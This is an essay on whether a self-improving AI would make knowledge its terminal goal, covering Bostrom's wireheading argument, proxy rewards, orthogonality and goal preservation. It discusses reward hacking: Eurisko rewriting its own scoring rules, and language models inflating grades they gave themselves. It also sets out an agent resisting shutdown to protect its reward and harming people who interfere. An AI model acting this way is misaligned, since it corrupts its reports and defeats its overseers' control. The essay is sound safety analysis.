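# Knowledge or Understanding as the Terminal Goal of a Self-Improving Agent

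## What would it mean for an agent to have knowledge as its terminal goal?

Some people have long thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to value knowledge above everything else. On this view, a machine that could inspect and rewrite its own program would recognise pleasure and reward as stand-ins for something else, drop them, and make understanding the world its purpose. Some of them add that such a machine would pose no danger to humans. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, a message to an internet mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) already called it popular to suppose that superintelligent machines would be "very intellectual/spiritual" and would pursue ideas with no thought of practical use. Bostrom was suspicious of this reasoning; he thought machines might behave that way if someone built them to, but saw no other reason to expect it.

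### Goals, rewards and proxies

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a person whose sister has pneumonia. The person wants to give her penicillin and wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both. But if the person came to think that penicillin would kill her, the person would immediately stop wanting to give it to her and would still want her to live just as much.

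The same case illustrates a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible histories or outcomes and that an idealised agent acts to maximise. Yudkowsky scores the sister's survival at 1 and her death at 0, and supposes that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by its probability. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3, so the agent gives it. Penicillin has no score of its own and matters only because it makes her survival more likely.

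For most agents, most of the time, knowledge is a means to other goals, like the penicillin. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better an agent expects to do at its existing goals if it learns something before acting. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that in the standard model this value is never negative, and is zero for any fact that will never change a decision. A test for penicillin allergy could be worth a great deal to the sister. The evolutionary history of the bacterium in her lungs is worth nothing if she gets the same treatment either way, but an agent with knowledge as a terminal goal would want to learn it anyway.

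Reward is a number that a learning system receives to mark how well it did, and training uses it to adjust the system's behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reward as a special case of utility, in which the agent receives an observation and a reward after each action, and its utility equals the latest reward. A utility function can instead score the whole history of actions and observations, which lets it express other goals, including a form of knowledge-seeking that favours histories the agent had thought improbable.

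Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they reward a proxy, a quantity that usually rises and falls with it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy reward to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that some baseline way of behaving produces. In traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive as they normally do. A driving policy that optimizes for average speed can break this correlation and end up with less of the true reward than typical human drivers get. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes a similar problem in classrooms, where teachers who concentrate on examination scores can raise the scores while neglecting the understanding the examination was meant to measure.

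A self-improving agent can change its own program, including the part that holds its goals. Everitt and colleagues model this by splitting every action into a move in the world and a choice of the utility function the agent will use at the next step. In their example, a chess program that is rewarded for winning discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command fixing its utility at 1 whatever happens. After that, it has no reason to play chess and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

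### True belief, understanding and curiosity

The designer of such an agent has to be careful about what "knowledge" means, because people use the word for different things. A true belief can be easy to acquire and unconnected to other beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), anyone can learn that it is raining by opening their eyes, without any idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Most philosophers would add that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person acquired it properly, for instance through good evidence or a reliable method.

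Understanding is a grasp of how things fit together and why. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses the tides to show the difference between knowing why something happens and understanding it. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but will probably keep asking questions until they see how the moon's pull causes them.

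In psychology, *Metacognition of curiosity* defines curiosity as a desire for information that does not lead directly to tangible benefits such as money or food. Philosophers disagree about what the curious person wants. Haziza argues in *Curious to Know* that it is knowledge, against a rival account on which the content of curiosity is a question rather than a proposition.

Having true beliefs, understanding and discovering things are different terminal goals. An agent that wanted as many true beliefs as possible could spend its time memorising telephone directories, while one that wanted understanding would look for laws instead. A curious agent wants to discover things, so a finished science might leave it with nothing to do, and it could have a motive to keep new puzzles coming. Arguments for one of these goals therefore do not carry over to the others. For example, evidence that curiosity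 makes a machine learn faster does not show that the machine will care about theories it has already completed.

### Bostrom's table of possible goals

In his 1997 message, Bostrom argued that what he called an "autopotent" system, one with complete power over and knowledge of itself, could not be motivated by pleasure because it would simply switch the pleasure on. He proposed giving it an external goal instead. Replying in the same thread, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggested that the system might want to do as its makers ask and also want to go on wanting that. In his answer of 4 February 1997, Bostrom accepted the point, conceded that calling such a value external had been misleading, and sorted possible goals into four kinds.

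| Kind of goal | What the agent cares about | Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | The condition of its own mind | Pleasure; believing a theorem |
| Internal sequence | How its mind came to be in that condition | Pleasure that comes from a virtuous act; believing a theorem as a result of checking that it is valid |
| External state | The condition of the world | Complexity in the world |
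| External sequence | How the world came to be in that condition | Complexity that natural evolution produced without human intervention |

Suppose an agent that can edit its own beliefs has the terminal goal of believing a theorem. Finding a proof might take years, but the agent could satisfy its goal in a moment by writing the belief into its memory, even if the theorem were false. This edit would not work if the goal were to believe the theorem because the agent had checked a valid proof. Forging a memory of the checking would not work either, as long as the utility function scores what happened rather than the agent's record of it. That condition is easy to state but hard to implement. An agent that judges its past only by its present memory is again pursuing an internal state.

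Bostrom made a similar point about physics. A system whose terminal goal is to solve a certain physics problem has no reason to make itself falsely believe it has succeeded, because it can foresee that the problem would remain unsolved. Yudkowsky explains this with the example of a parent trying to save a son's life. The parent has to imagine the son alive, which happens in the parent's head, but the imagined outcome is a living son. A planner would aim for the mere belief that the son is alive only if its utility function scored that belief.

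Both of Bostrom's examples of knowledge come from mathematics, where a mind can do all the checking internally. But the truth of a belief about the tides or bacteria depends on something outside the mind that holds it. The goal of having an accurate picture of the world is therefore both internal and external, because it requires the agent's beliefs to match the world. An agent with this goal gains nothing from planting false beliefs in itself, but it could take another shortcut by changing the world to fit its beliefs. For example, it could burn down a forest and correctly believe that no beetles live there, instead of counting them.

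Philosophers also disagree about how much the way someone acquires a belief matters. In a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche that is full of errors. The reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig accepts that this reader could come to understand the subject, while Pritchard and others hold that understanding cannot come from such luck. Anyone writing "understanding" into a utility function would have to take a side, because that choice determines which shortcuts satisfy the agent's goal.

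### Intelligence and goals

Most of the argument about whether intelligent agents would favour knowledge over other goals draws on two theses from Bostrom's 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any terminal goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom calls terminal goals "final" goals. His examples are machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

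Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational but could still plan superbly. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a superb planner might lack the ability to understand them. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy.

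Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to large language models, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. That may well be how these systems get their values, but it doesn't settle what other kinds of mind are possible. Heylighen also argues more broadly that an intelligence whose values were separate from its knowledge would have to evaluate more possibilities than any physical computer could handle, so no realistic utility function could be computed. This is a good objection to an agent that maximises exactly in an open-ended world, but a weaker one to an agent that estimates and takes shortcuts, as human planners do.

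The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of terminal goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's terminal goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He expects agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason they value better thinking. An agent with almost any goal will therefore learn a lot, and an observer who saw it studying physics could not tell from that alone whether it valued knowledge of physics for its own sake.

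He qualifies this claim too. Learning takes time and storage, an agent with good advisers may need to know little, and some goals call for ignorance. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formally tests the thesis for power, which he takes to include information. He asks what an agent would do if its utility function were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He finds that power is useful in general, but that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. The thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

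Keeping terminal goals unchanged is the item on Bostrom's list that bears most directly on self-improving agents, because it gives an agent a reason not to replace its old goal with knowledge. Bostrom allows exceptions: an agent might change its goals to win the trust of partners, or to free the storage used by a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever need. Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent which judges changes by its present utility function will not choose to alter that function. Everitt and colleagues later extended the result to every optimal policy of an agent that also foresees the effects of modifying itself. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) objects that an agent can abandon a goal without neglecting the means to any goal it has, so being good at choosing means does not alone require it to keep the goal. The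 proofs still hold for agents that meet their assumptions, but the objection casts doubt on extending the conclusion to every rational agent.

### Three separate claims

The view that a self-improving mind would live for understanding, and would be safe, combines three claims:

1. Knowledge can be a terminal goal.
2. Capable agents would tend to adopt it.
3. An agent that had adopted it would be benign.

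Humans may already have knowledge as a terminal goal. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* page lists curiosity among the things that evolution favoured because they helped people reproduce and that people now value for their own sake, though it cautions that nobody knows whether human terminal values are clearly distinct from instrumental ones. But this gives no reason to expect capable agents in general to adopt the goal. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an intelligent agent could care about knowledge or equally well about counting sand. Bostrom warns against simply assuming that a superintelligence will share human traits such as scientific curiosity. He says people might build curiosity in on purpose, but a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to make.

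Even if every capable agent adopted knowledge as its terminal goal, people would not necessarily be safe. The pi machine is a narrow knowledge-seeker that will never run out of decimals to calculate. More computers would let it calculate more of them, so in many situations it has reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats. Bostrom notes that humans are possible threats and certainly physical resources. The machine would cooperate with people for as long as it expected cooperation to yield more decimals than destroying them. An agent that sought broader knowledge might treat people differently, since they are among the things there are to understand, but it could want to study them without wanting to protect them. Conversely, engineers might succeed in building a harmless knowledge-seeker even if no machine would ever become one unprompted.

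## Would an agent that can rewrite itself simply switch on its own pleasure?

Bostrom's mailing-list message of January 1997 contains an argument for expecting a self-improving mind to give up pleasure. He imagined an "autopotent" system that might rewire itself with a robot arm or rewrite its own program, and would understand itself roughly as a superb future neuroscientist might understand a brain. Bostrom thought superintelligences would tend to become autopotent because they would easily learn how they worked and would gain control of themselves, either with people's permission or through cunning.

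Suppose the makers of an autopotent system try to motivate it with pleasure and pain. They give it a difficult physics problem and promise it pleasure for solving it. The argument then has five steps:

1. The system's terminal goal is to feel pleasure, and solving the problem is only a means to that.
2. The system can produce the pleasure directly by altering itself. It can even put itself into exactly the state it would have reached by solving the problem.
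3. This is much easier than physics, and the pleasure can be as intense as possible and last indefinitely.
4. The system will therefore switch on the pleasure and ignore the physics problem, along with every other problem.
5. So "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist".

An egoistic hedonist here is an agent whose only terminal goal is its own pleasure. Bostrom's remedy was to make solving the physics problem the agent's terminal goal instead.

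### Would the agent abandon its task?

Wireheading means producing one's own reward or pleasure signal directly instead of doing what the signal is supposed to mark. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that, in a simple setting, wireheading always has a higher expected reward than honest work. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. One action, available at every step, always produces a reward of 1, while honest work produces at most r on average, where r is less than 1. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying each by γ, a number below 1, for every step it has to wait.

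An agent that wireheads at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. An agent that works for one step and wireheads from then on collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The first total is higher by at least 1 − r, however patient the agent is (that is, for any γ). Even if work gives a reward of 0.95 per step, one step of it lowers the agent's total by 0.05.

The proof covers an agent that acts to maximise the reward it receives. Bostrom's first step assumes the same thing. This step is the easiest to doubt, because rewarding a system does not by itself make reward its terminal goal. Training with reward could shape a system's behaviour without the system ever aiming at reward. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since the shortcut appeals to the system only "if its ultimate goal was to experience the reward".

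Bostrom's argument applies whether or not a machine can feel anything, as long as the agent wants some internal signal to be high and can set it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses research by Ren and colleagues on what they call functional pleasure and pain in language models. Across 42 models, the models' reports about their own state correlated moderately, at 0.47 on average, with how they later ranked pairs of experiences. Ren and colleagues took no position on whether the models were conscious.

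### The rats that gave wireheading its name

The name comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner ran on rats in the 1950s. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. The experimenters then built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and it did so energetically and persistently. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will pursue this stimulation over food and water. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a starker account in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), in which the animals crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and died early.

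Researchers first thought the current caused pleasure, but observations described in *Seeking motivation and reward* suggest that it drives seeking. The same stimulation makes animals move forward and sniff more, and it strengthens their efforts to get other rewards. A rat might therefore press the lever again and again without enjoying it much. Unlike the rat, an autopotent agent that wanted enjoyment could find out which of its circuits produced it before changing any of them.

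The rats also learned to wirehead without planning it, after people implanted the electrode and supplied the lever. Yampolskiy describes a closer precedent in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that changed its own heuristics and goals to make discoveries in many fields. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found it "dead" in the morning. Eurisko had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could meet the new standard by doing nothing. On another occasion, one of its rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it appeared to deserve some credit for anything good that happened.

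Lenat built Eurisko to find things out, and it had no pleasure to switch on. It still ended up with a high score and no discoveries, because it could edit the standard it used to judge itself. Lenat dealt with this by separating the reward code from the code that Eurisko could change.

### Would an agent in permanent bliss be unstable?

Bostrom claims in his fifth step that a hedonistic agent would be unstable. If "stable" means that the agent keeps doing the job its makers gave it, this follows from the fourth step. But "stable" could also mean that the agent keeps its terminal goal and continues to exist. The agent still wants pleasure after it rewires itself, and the argument does not show that it would cease to exist.

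An agent that switched on its own pleasure might also defend itself. The proof by Africa and Ting assumes that the wireheading action is available in every state, but a real agent would have to protect its hardware and power supply to keep it available. If pleasure gives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total for permanent pleasure is 100. A 1 per cent chance after each step that someone switches the agent off for good reduces the expected total to about 50. The agent would gain by going without pleasure for up to 34 steps if that permanently removed the danger, and it would gain more if it could protect itself without giving up any pleasure.

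Yampolskiy lists more extreme versions of this worry. A machine might subdue or kill people to stop them from interfering with its reward, or convert the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number representing its total reward. The second scenario needs a reward with no upper limit. If reward cannot exceed 1, as in Africa and Ting's model, the agent has no reason to store a larger number, but it still has a reason to protect its current reward.

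Some wireheaded systems would be harmless. An agent that cares only about its present feelings has no reason to plan for later. An agent that damages its ability to plan while rewiring itself could not defend anything. Eurisko shut itself off. But Bostrom's agent wants pleasure of "indefinite duration", and if it can still plan, it has a motive to stop anyone from ending that pleasure. Its makers would get no physics from it and might be unable to turn it off.

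### Hanson's reply

Hanson credited *The Society of Mind*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, for his idea of a system that wants to keep wanting what its makers ask. Bostrom replied that he had meant something similar when he wrote that pleasure could play a part in the agent's motivation, provided the agent also thought it bad to tamper with that motivation. This objection to tampering was the value he conceded was internal.

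The concession matters because it means that an autopotent agent does not need an external goal to keep working. It could want only the pleasure that comes from solving physics problems, which it would not get by switching pleasure on directly. The argument therefore rules out only agents that do not care where their pleasure comes from.

Hanson's reply shows that such an agent is possible, but not that agents will tend to have this preference. Someone would have to build the preference in before the agent gained control of itself, and a ban on direct tampering might leave indirect routes open. Yampolskiy notes, for example, that a superintelligence could get someone else to make the change. In the same 1997 message, Bostrom argued that technology for editing desires gives power to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An agent that can choose what it enjoys will enjoy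 whatever its second-order desires favour, so an observer would need to know those desires to predict its behaviour.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, claimed much more generally that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption. Yampolskiy quotes his example of a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins over its future. The machine keeps this count in memory and could increase it directly. But if it represents chess and winning correctly, it will predict that a version of itself that spends its time raising the count will win fewer games, and it will reject the change.

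This gives the chess machine a reason to leave its counter alone even if it has no separate preference for stability. But it would not stop Bostrom's hedonist from switching on its own pleasure, because pleasure is the terminal goal that agent would be protecting.

### How common would wireheading be?

Brian Tomasik (2014) suspects that wireheading would be fairly rare, because most agents would be either too dumb to do it deliberately or smart enough not to want to. Simple learners have no model of their own reward system, though they can still wirehead by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. Agents with a good model of the world could work out how to wirehead, but those that care about the world will see that faking their reward signal would stop them from changing the world in the ways they want. Tomasik gives the same explanation for why people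 would refuse to enter an experience machine, an imagined device that would make them falsely believe everything was perfect.

Tomasik thinks the difference depends on which utility function the agent uses to evaluate an action. An agent that uses the function it will have afterwards can choose an action that rewrites that function to give the highest possible score. An agent that uses its present function, like the one in Hibbard's proof, cannot raise its score so easily this way. But an agent whose present function scores only its own future pleasure would still choose the switch. Tomasik's reasoning works for agents whose present function scores something else, and he was unsure of it, partly because he had heard of real AIs that had wireheaded.

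The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave Tomasik a different reason to expect few wireheads: the AIs that do not wirehead would be the ones to survive. Similar selection may partly explain the caution of people who refuse drugs. Yampolskiy accepts that competition could weed out wireheads among machines up to roughly human level, but points out that a single superintelligence with no rivals would not face this pressure.

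He also doubts that agents could predict the effects of changing themselves well enough to avoid wireheading by mistake. He argues that even a machine that judged 99 per cent of its self-modifications correctly would go astray as soon as someone turned it on, because it would make trillions of decisions per second. This calculation treats every decision as a self-modification and ignores that an agent could leave itself alone whenever it was unsure. The worry is still reasonable, since a self-improving agent has to change itself at some point and cannot foresee everything.

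Africa and Ting tested a simple kind of wireheading in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did a task and graded their own answers, and in one version the grade became the reward. When Llama wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in this version, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when an external measure set the reward. Some of the grade inflation was ordinary overconfidence, because grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on reward. The gap grew to about 0.92 when grades determined the reward. Wireheading did not always stop a model from doing the task, since Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right.

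The models had an easy way to cheat, and training strengthened whatever earned a high reward. This made them more like rats with a lever than like an agent that studies its own design and decides to alter it. The experiment shows that a learning process will find this shortcut when designers leave it available, but it provides little evidence about whether a capable planner would choose it.

### Why attach pleasure to inquiry?

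In the same message, Bostrom cited the power to rewire pleasure as a reason to doubt that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual pursuits. People who study something useless often do so because they enjoy it, but an autopotent agent could have as much enjoyment as it liked without studying anything. He also asked why an agent that can attach pleasure to any activity wouldn't choose one that also serves a practical purpose. He allowed that there might be subtle answers, and said he only wanted to warn against assuming that the laws of human motivation would apply to superintelligences.

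One answer is that the agent might already enjoy inquiry and want to go on enjoying it, as in Hanson's proposal. But this depends on what the agent wanted at the start, since an agent that began with a love of chess could keep that in the same way. Another answer is that knowledge helps with almost everything else, but that makes it an instrumental goal. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) similarly wrote that people like to think of the search for knowledge as good in itself but ultimately use knowledge to get whatever else they want.

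Bostrom's argument gives anyone who wants an autopotent agent to do useful work a reason not to give it the terminal goal of feeling pleasure from any source. But the argument gives no reason to choose knowledge over other goals that an agent cannot achieve just by turning up a signal in its own head, such as solving a physics problem, increasing the complexity of the world or counting the sand on Boracay.

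The argument also doesn't support the idea that an intelligent mind would realize that pleasure isn't worth pursuing and stop. The hedonist in Bostrom's example understands pleasure well and uses that understanding to get as much of it as possible, without looking for a better purpose. The people who build the agent choose its external goal because they want their physics problem solved.

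## If reward is only a proxy, is what it stands for the agent's real purpose?

Someone could reply that Bostrom's hedonist has missed something, because pleasure and reward only ever stood in for something else. The argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution or a designer gave the agent pleasure or reward to stand in for something else.
2. An agent that understood itself well enough would discover this.
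3. An agent that discovers it has been pursuing a stand-in will drop it and pursue the real thing.
4. So a self-improving agent will drop pleasure and reward and pursue what they stand for.

To conclude that the agent's real purpose is knowledge, the argument also requires that reward stand for understanding, and usually it doesn't. Human pleasure, if it stands for anything, stands for reproductive success, and a chess program's reward stands for winning at chess. Even if the four steps worked, they would produce a mind devoted to understanding only where someone had set up the reward to encourage understanding.

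*The Singularity* (2006), a blog post, starts from the same idea about pleasure and reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses the term "self-corruption" for what happens when an entity becomes clever enough to outsmart its own internal measures of success, as people do with contraception, junk food and drugs. The post warns, as Yampolskiy does, that natural selection would not restrain a single giant machine. In its imagined timetable, the machine corrupts itself three minutes after reaching its peak. On this view, intelligence makes it easier for the machine to satisfy its measures of success without serving its original purpose, and does nothing to bring it back to that purpose.

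### Whose proxy?

The argument looks stronger than it is because the word "proxy" can describe three different relationships.

Sweet tastes and sexual pleasure are evolution's proxies for reproductive success. The two were correlated with it among our ancestors, so genes for brains that enjoyed them spread. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that if people maximise an internal reward signal, evolution shaped it over millions of years, and it isn't obvious how the body generates it. Saying that such a pleasure "stands for" reproduction describes how the pleasure evolved.

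A reward function can be a designer's proxy, like average speed in the traffic example. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that the standard mathematical framework defines the best behaviour for a given reward function but doesn't describe where the function came from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) separates the agent's own goals from those of its designer, who may see things the agent never sees.

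An agent can also have proxies of its own. A chess program cannot search every game to its end, so it might estimate its chance of winning by counting the pieces on each side. If it finds that giving up its queen forces checkmate, it will do so even though this lowers its piece count, because its utility function scores wins and the count only helps to predict them. An agent that discovers such a proxy is inaccurate has a reason to switch, as in the penicillin case.

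The argument needs one meaning of "proxy" that makes both its first and third steps true. Evolution and designers do install stand-ins, but an agent has a reason to drop a stand-in only when it stands for something the agent already wants. Suppose a program's utility function scores the reward it receives. When it discovers that its designer wanted good chess, it has learned a fact about the designer. It could predict the designer's disappointment perfectly without losing any utility. (Whether training produces programs that want reward in this way is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

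### What people did when they found out

Humans have found out what some of their pleasures evolved for. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Natural selection favours whatever raises this quantity, yet people enjoy sex whether or not it could produce a child. Many people now know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, and they still use contraception.

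Yudkowsky explains that evolution did not directly make people want fitness because an animal's brain could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Selection instead favoured brains that made eating fat rewarding. When humans later became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already enjoyed. The writer Robert Wright, whom Econlib (2010) quotes on contraception, similarly says that selection made people love sex and then love the children who arrived nine months later, without necessarily making them want children beforehand.

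Many people want children, but in *A lot of people want kids*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this doesn't mean they share evolution's aim of spreading their genes. They reason that people with that aim would compete to donate sperm and eggs, whereas in reality the banks have to pay donors. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing the child's personality. They expect that many parents would be delighted, although the treatment would wipe out the parents' genes. This is a prediction about an imaginary technology, but it separates the desire for a child from the desire to pass on one's genes, two desires that normally go together.

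*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects that humans are an enormous success by evolution's standard, since there are so many copies of their genes. That may be a good reply to someone who uses the human case to predict disaster from AI. But the proxy argument is about what agents aim at, and a population can grow without its members aiming at growth. The reply to the proxy argument needs only the modest claim that people regularly trade genetic fitness for other things, which *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates from more controversial claims about how AI will turn out.

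Learning about a proxy does sometimes change people's behaviour. Yudkowsky writes in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Read the Sequences) that taste buds once led people to scarce calories and now lead them to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Someone who reads this might well eat less ice cream, but they would be acting on a wish to stay healthy that they had before they learned how taste evolved.

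*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) calls surviving long enough to replicate the terminal goal of a biological agent, and treats finding food and regulating temperature as instrumental goals. But replication is not the terminal goal of a couple using contraception. The paper also traces reward back to the body's need to keep certain quantities within safe limits, and traces those limits back to evolution. Following this chain to find the real purpose of pleasure leads to replication, with understanding as only one of the things that helped organisms replicate.

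The human case is limited evidence because it concerns one species, which has known about natural selection for less than two centuries and cannot yet rewrite its own desires. It doesn't rule out that some agents would adopt the purpose behind their pleasures. But the argument is that any agent that sees itself clearly would do so, and a biologist who uses contraception is a counterexample. A defender could reply that the biologist still doesn't see clearly enough, but would then have to say which fact the biologist is missing.

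### An agent that is unsure what its reward means

The proxy argument is stronger for an agent that is uncertain about its own goal, because such an agent could treat its reward as evidence of what it ought to pursue. In *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer has a true reward function in mind and picks a proxy from a set of options, hoping that an agent trained on the proxy will do well by the true function. The agent then infers from the proxy what the designer probably wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption behind this inference, which is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. A proxy might fail elsewhere, so the agent can be cautious in situations where its guesses about the true reward disagree.

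Suppose a designer gives a question-answering system one point whenever a human judge marks an answer correct. The system assigns a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the designer wants true answers and 0.2 to the hypothesis that the designer wants answers the judge likes. The judge makes no mistakes during training, so both hypotheses explain the designer's choice equally well and the probabilities do not change. The system then gets a question on which the judge is wrong. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the true answer has an expected utility of 0.8 and the answer the judge likes has 0.2, so the system gives the true answer and forgoes the point.

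This system looks past its reward, as the argument predicts, but only because its makers gave it three things:

- a utility function that scores what the designer wanted instead of the reward that arrives;
- a prior, meaning a set of starting probabilities, over what the designer might have wanted;
- a model of how designers choose proxies.

If the makers change only the utility function, so that it scores the points received, the system will hold the same beliefs about the designer but give the judge the false answer. The prior matters too, because if it assigns zero probability to the designer wanting truth, evidence can't raise that probability. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) models agents that learn their values in a similar way, by updating a probability distribution over values as new information arrives. These agents can change their minds about what is worth pursuing,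 but they do so by a rule they had from the start.

Even an agent that wants the true reward may have no reason to change its behaviour when it learns that its reward is only a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function coherent if it equals the expected true reward, given that function. If an agent has a coherent proxy and no other evidence about the true reward, maximising the proxy also maximises the expected true reward. To do better, the agent would have to learn something about where the two differ.

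In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tries to show that an agent could revise its terminal goal without a deeper goal to guide it. He begins with a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its terminal goal for a reason, the reason must rest on some standard, which then looks like its real terminal goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. But people do seem to learn what they really want, as Ebenezer Scrooge does when he comes to value good cheer over money.

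Petersen responds that much practical reasoning fills in the details of vague goals. A machine with the goal of maximising paperclips has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long does, and whether a clip still counts if no paper is left for it to hold. It can settle such questions by looking for the most coherent combination of its beliefs and desires. Petersen holds that coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself.

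This is a reasonable account of how an agent might work out a goal it only half understands. But the answers depend on where the agent started, and a machine that is unsure about staples has little reason to conclude that it wanted to understand physics all along. The account is also less useful for a goal such as keeping one number in memory as high as possible, which leaves few details to fill in. Petersen recognises this and treats such simple goals, including those of agents that short-circuit their own reward, as a separate problem. He thinks coherence matters more in an agent with many reward signals, because the agent must decide how to trade them off.

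### Curiosity is a proxy too

Yudkowsky lists "discovering important truths" alongside eating and forming alliances among the activities that evolution came to reward. Human curiosity responds to particular features of problems, and he thinks this is because investigating such problems helped our ancestors leave more descendants. If a clear-sighted agent should give up pleasure because pleasure evolved as a stand-in for reproductive success, it should give up its love of knowledge for the same reason. The same goes for a machine whose designers reward it for exploring because exploration helps it do its job.

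Someone who wants to favour knowledge over pleasure therefore needs a relevant difference between them. Being harder to fake is not enough, because a count of the sand on Boracay is also hard to fake, and nobody thinks this makes counting sand every agent's real purpose. The enjoyment of discovery, however, is as easy to fake as any other pleasure, so an agent whose curiosity aimed at that feeling could also wirehead.

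A second possible argument is that an agent needs knowledge to discover that pleasure is a proxy, so giving up on truth would undermine that discovery. But the agent could rely on true beliefs here as a means, as it does everywhere else. For example, a drug user who reads up on brain chemistry to get a better high depends on accurate information, but the high is still the goal.

Evolutionary debunking arguments suggest a third difference. These arguments try to undermine a belief by showing that evolution would have led people to hold it whether or not it was true. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* explores how they bear on methods for giving AI systems good values. Our ancestors needed roughly accurate beliefs about where predators were, so an evolutionary explanation of eyesight gives people some reason to trust it. We have no similar reason to think pleasure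 had to be truly good to help anyone survive. But this difference concerns whether human faculties are reliable, and it doesn't show that knowledge is worth wanting for its own sake. That belief is just as open to debunking as the same belief about pleasure.

Yudkowsky grants that the human taste for novelty, complexity and challenge comes from the same evolutionary process as everything else people want, but he doesn't see that as a reason to give it up.

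### Can every goal be expressed as reward?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If this is right, an agent devoted to understanding also maximises a reward, one that measures how much it understands. The proxy argument treats reward and understanding as competing goals, but an agent that gave up reward for understanding would then be exchanging one reward function for another.

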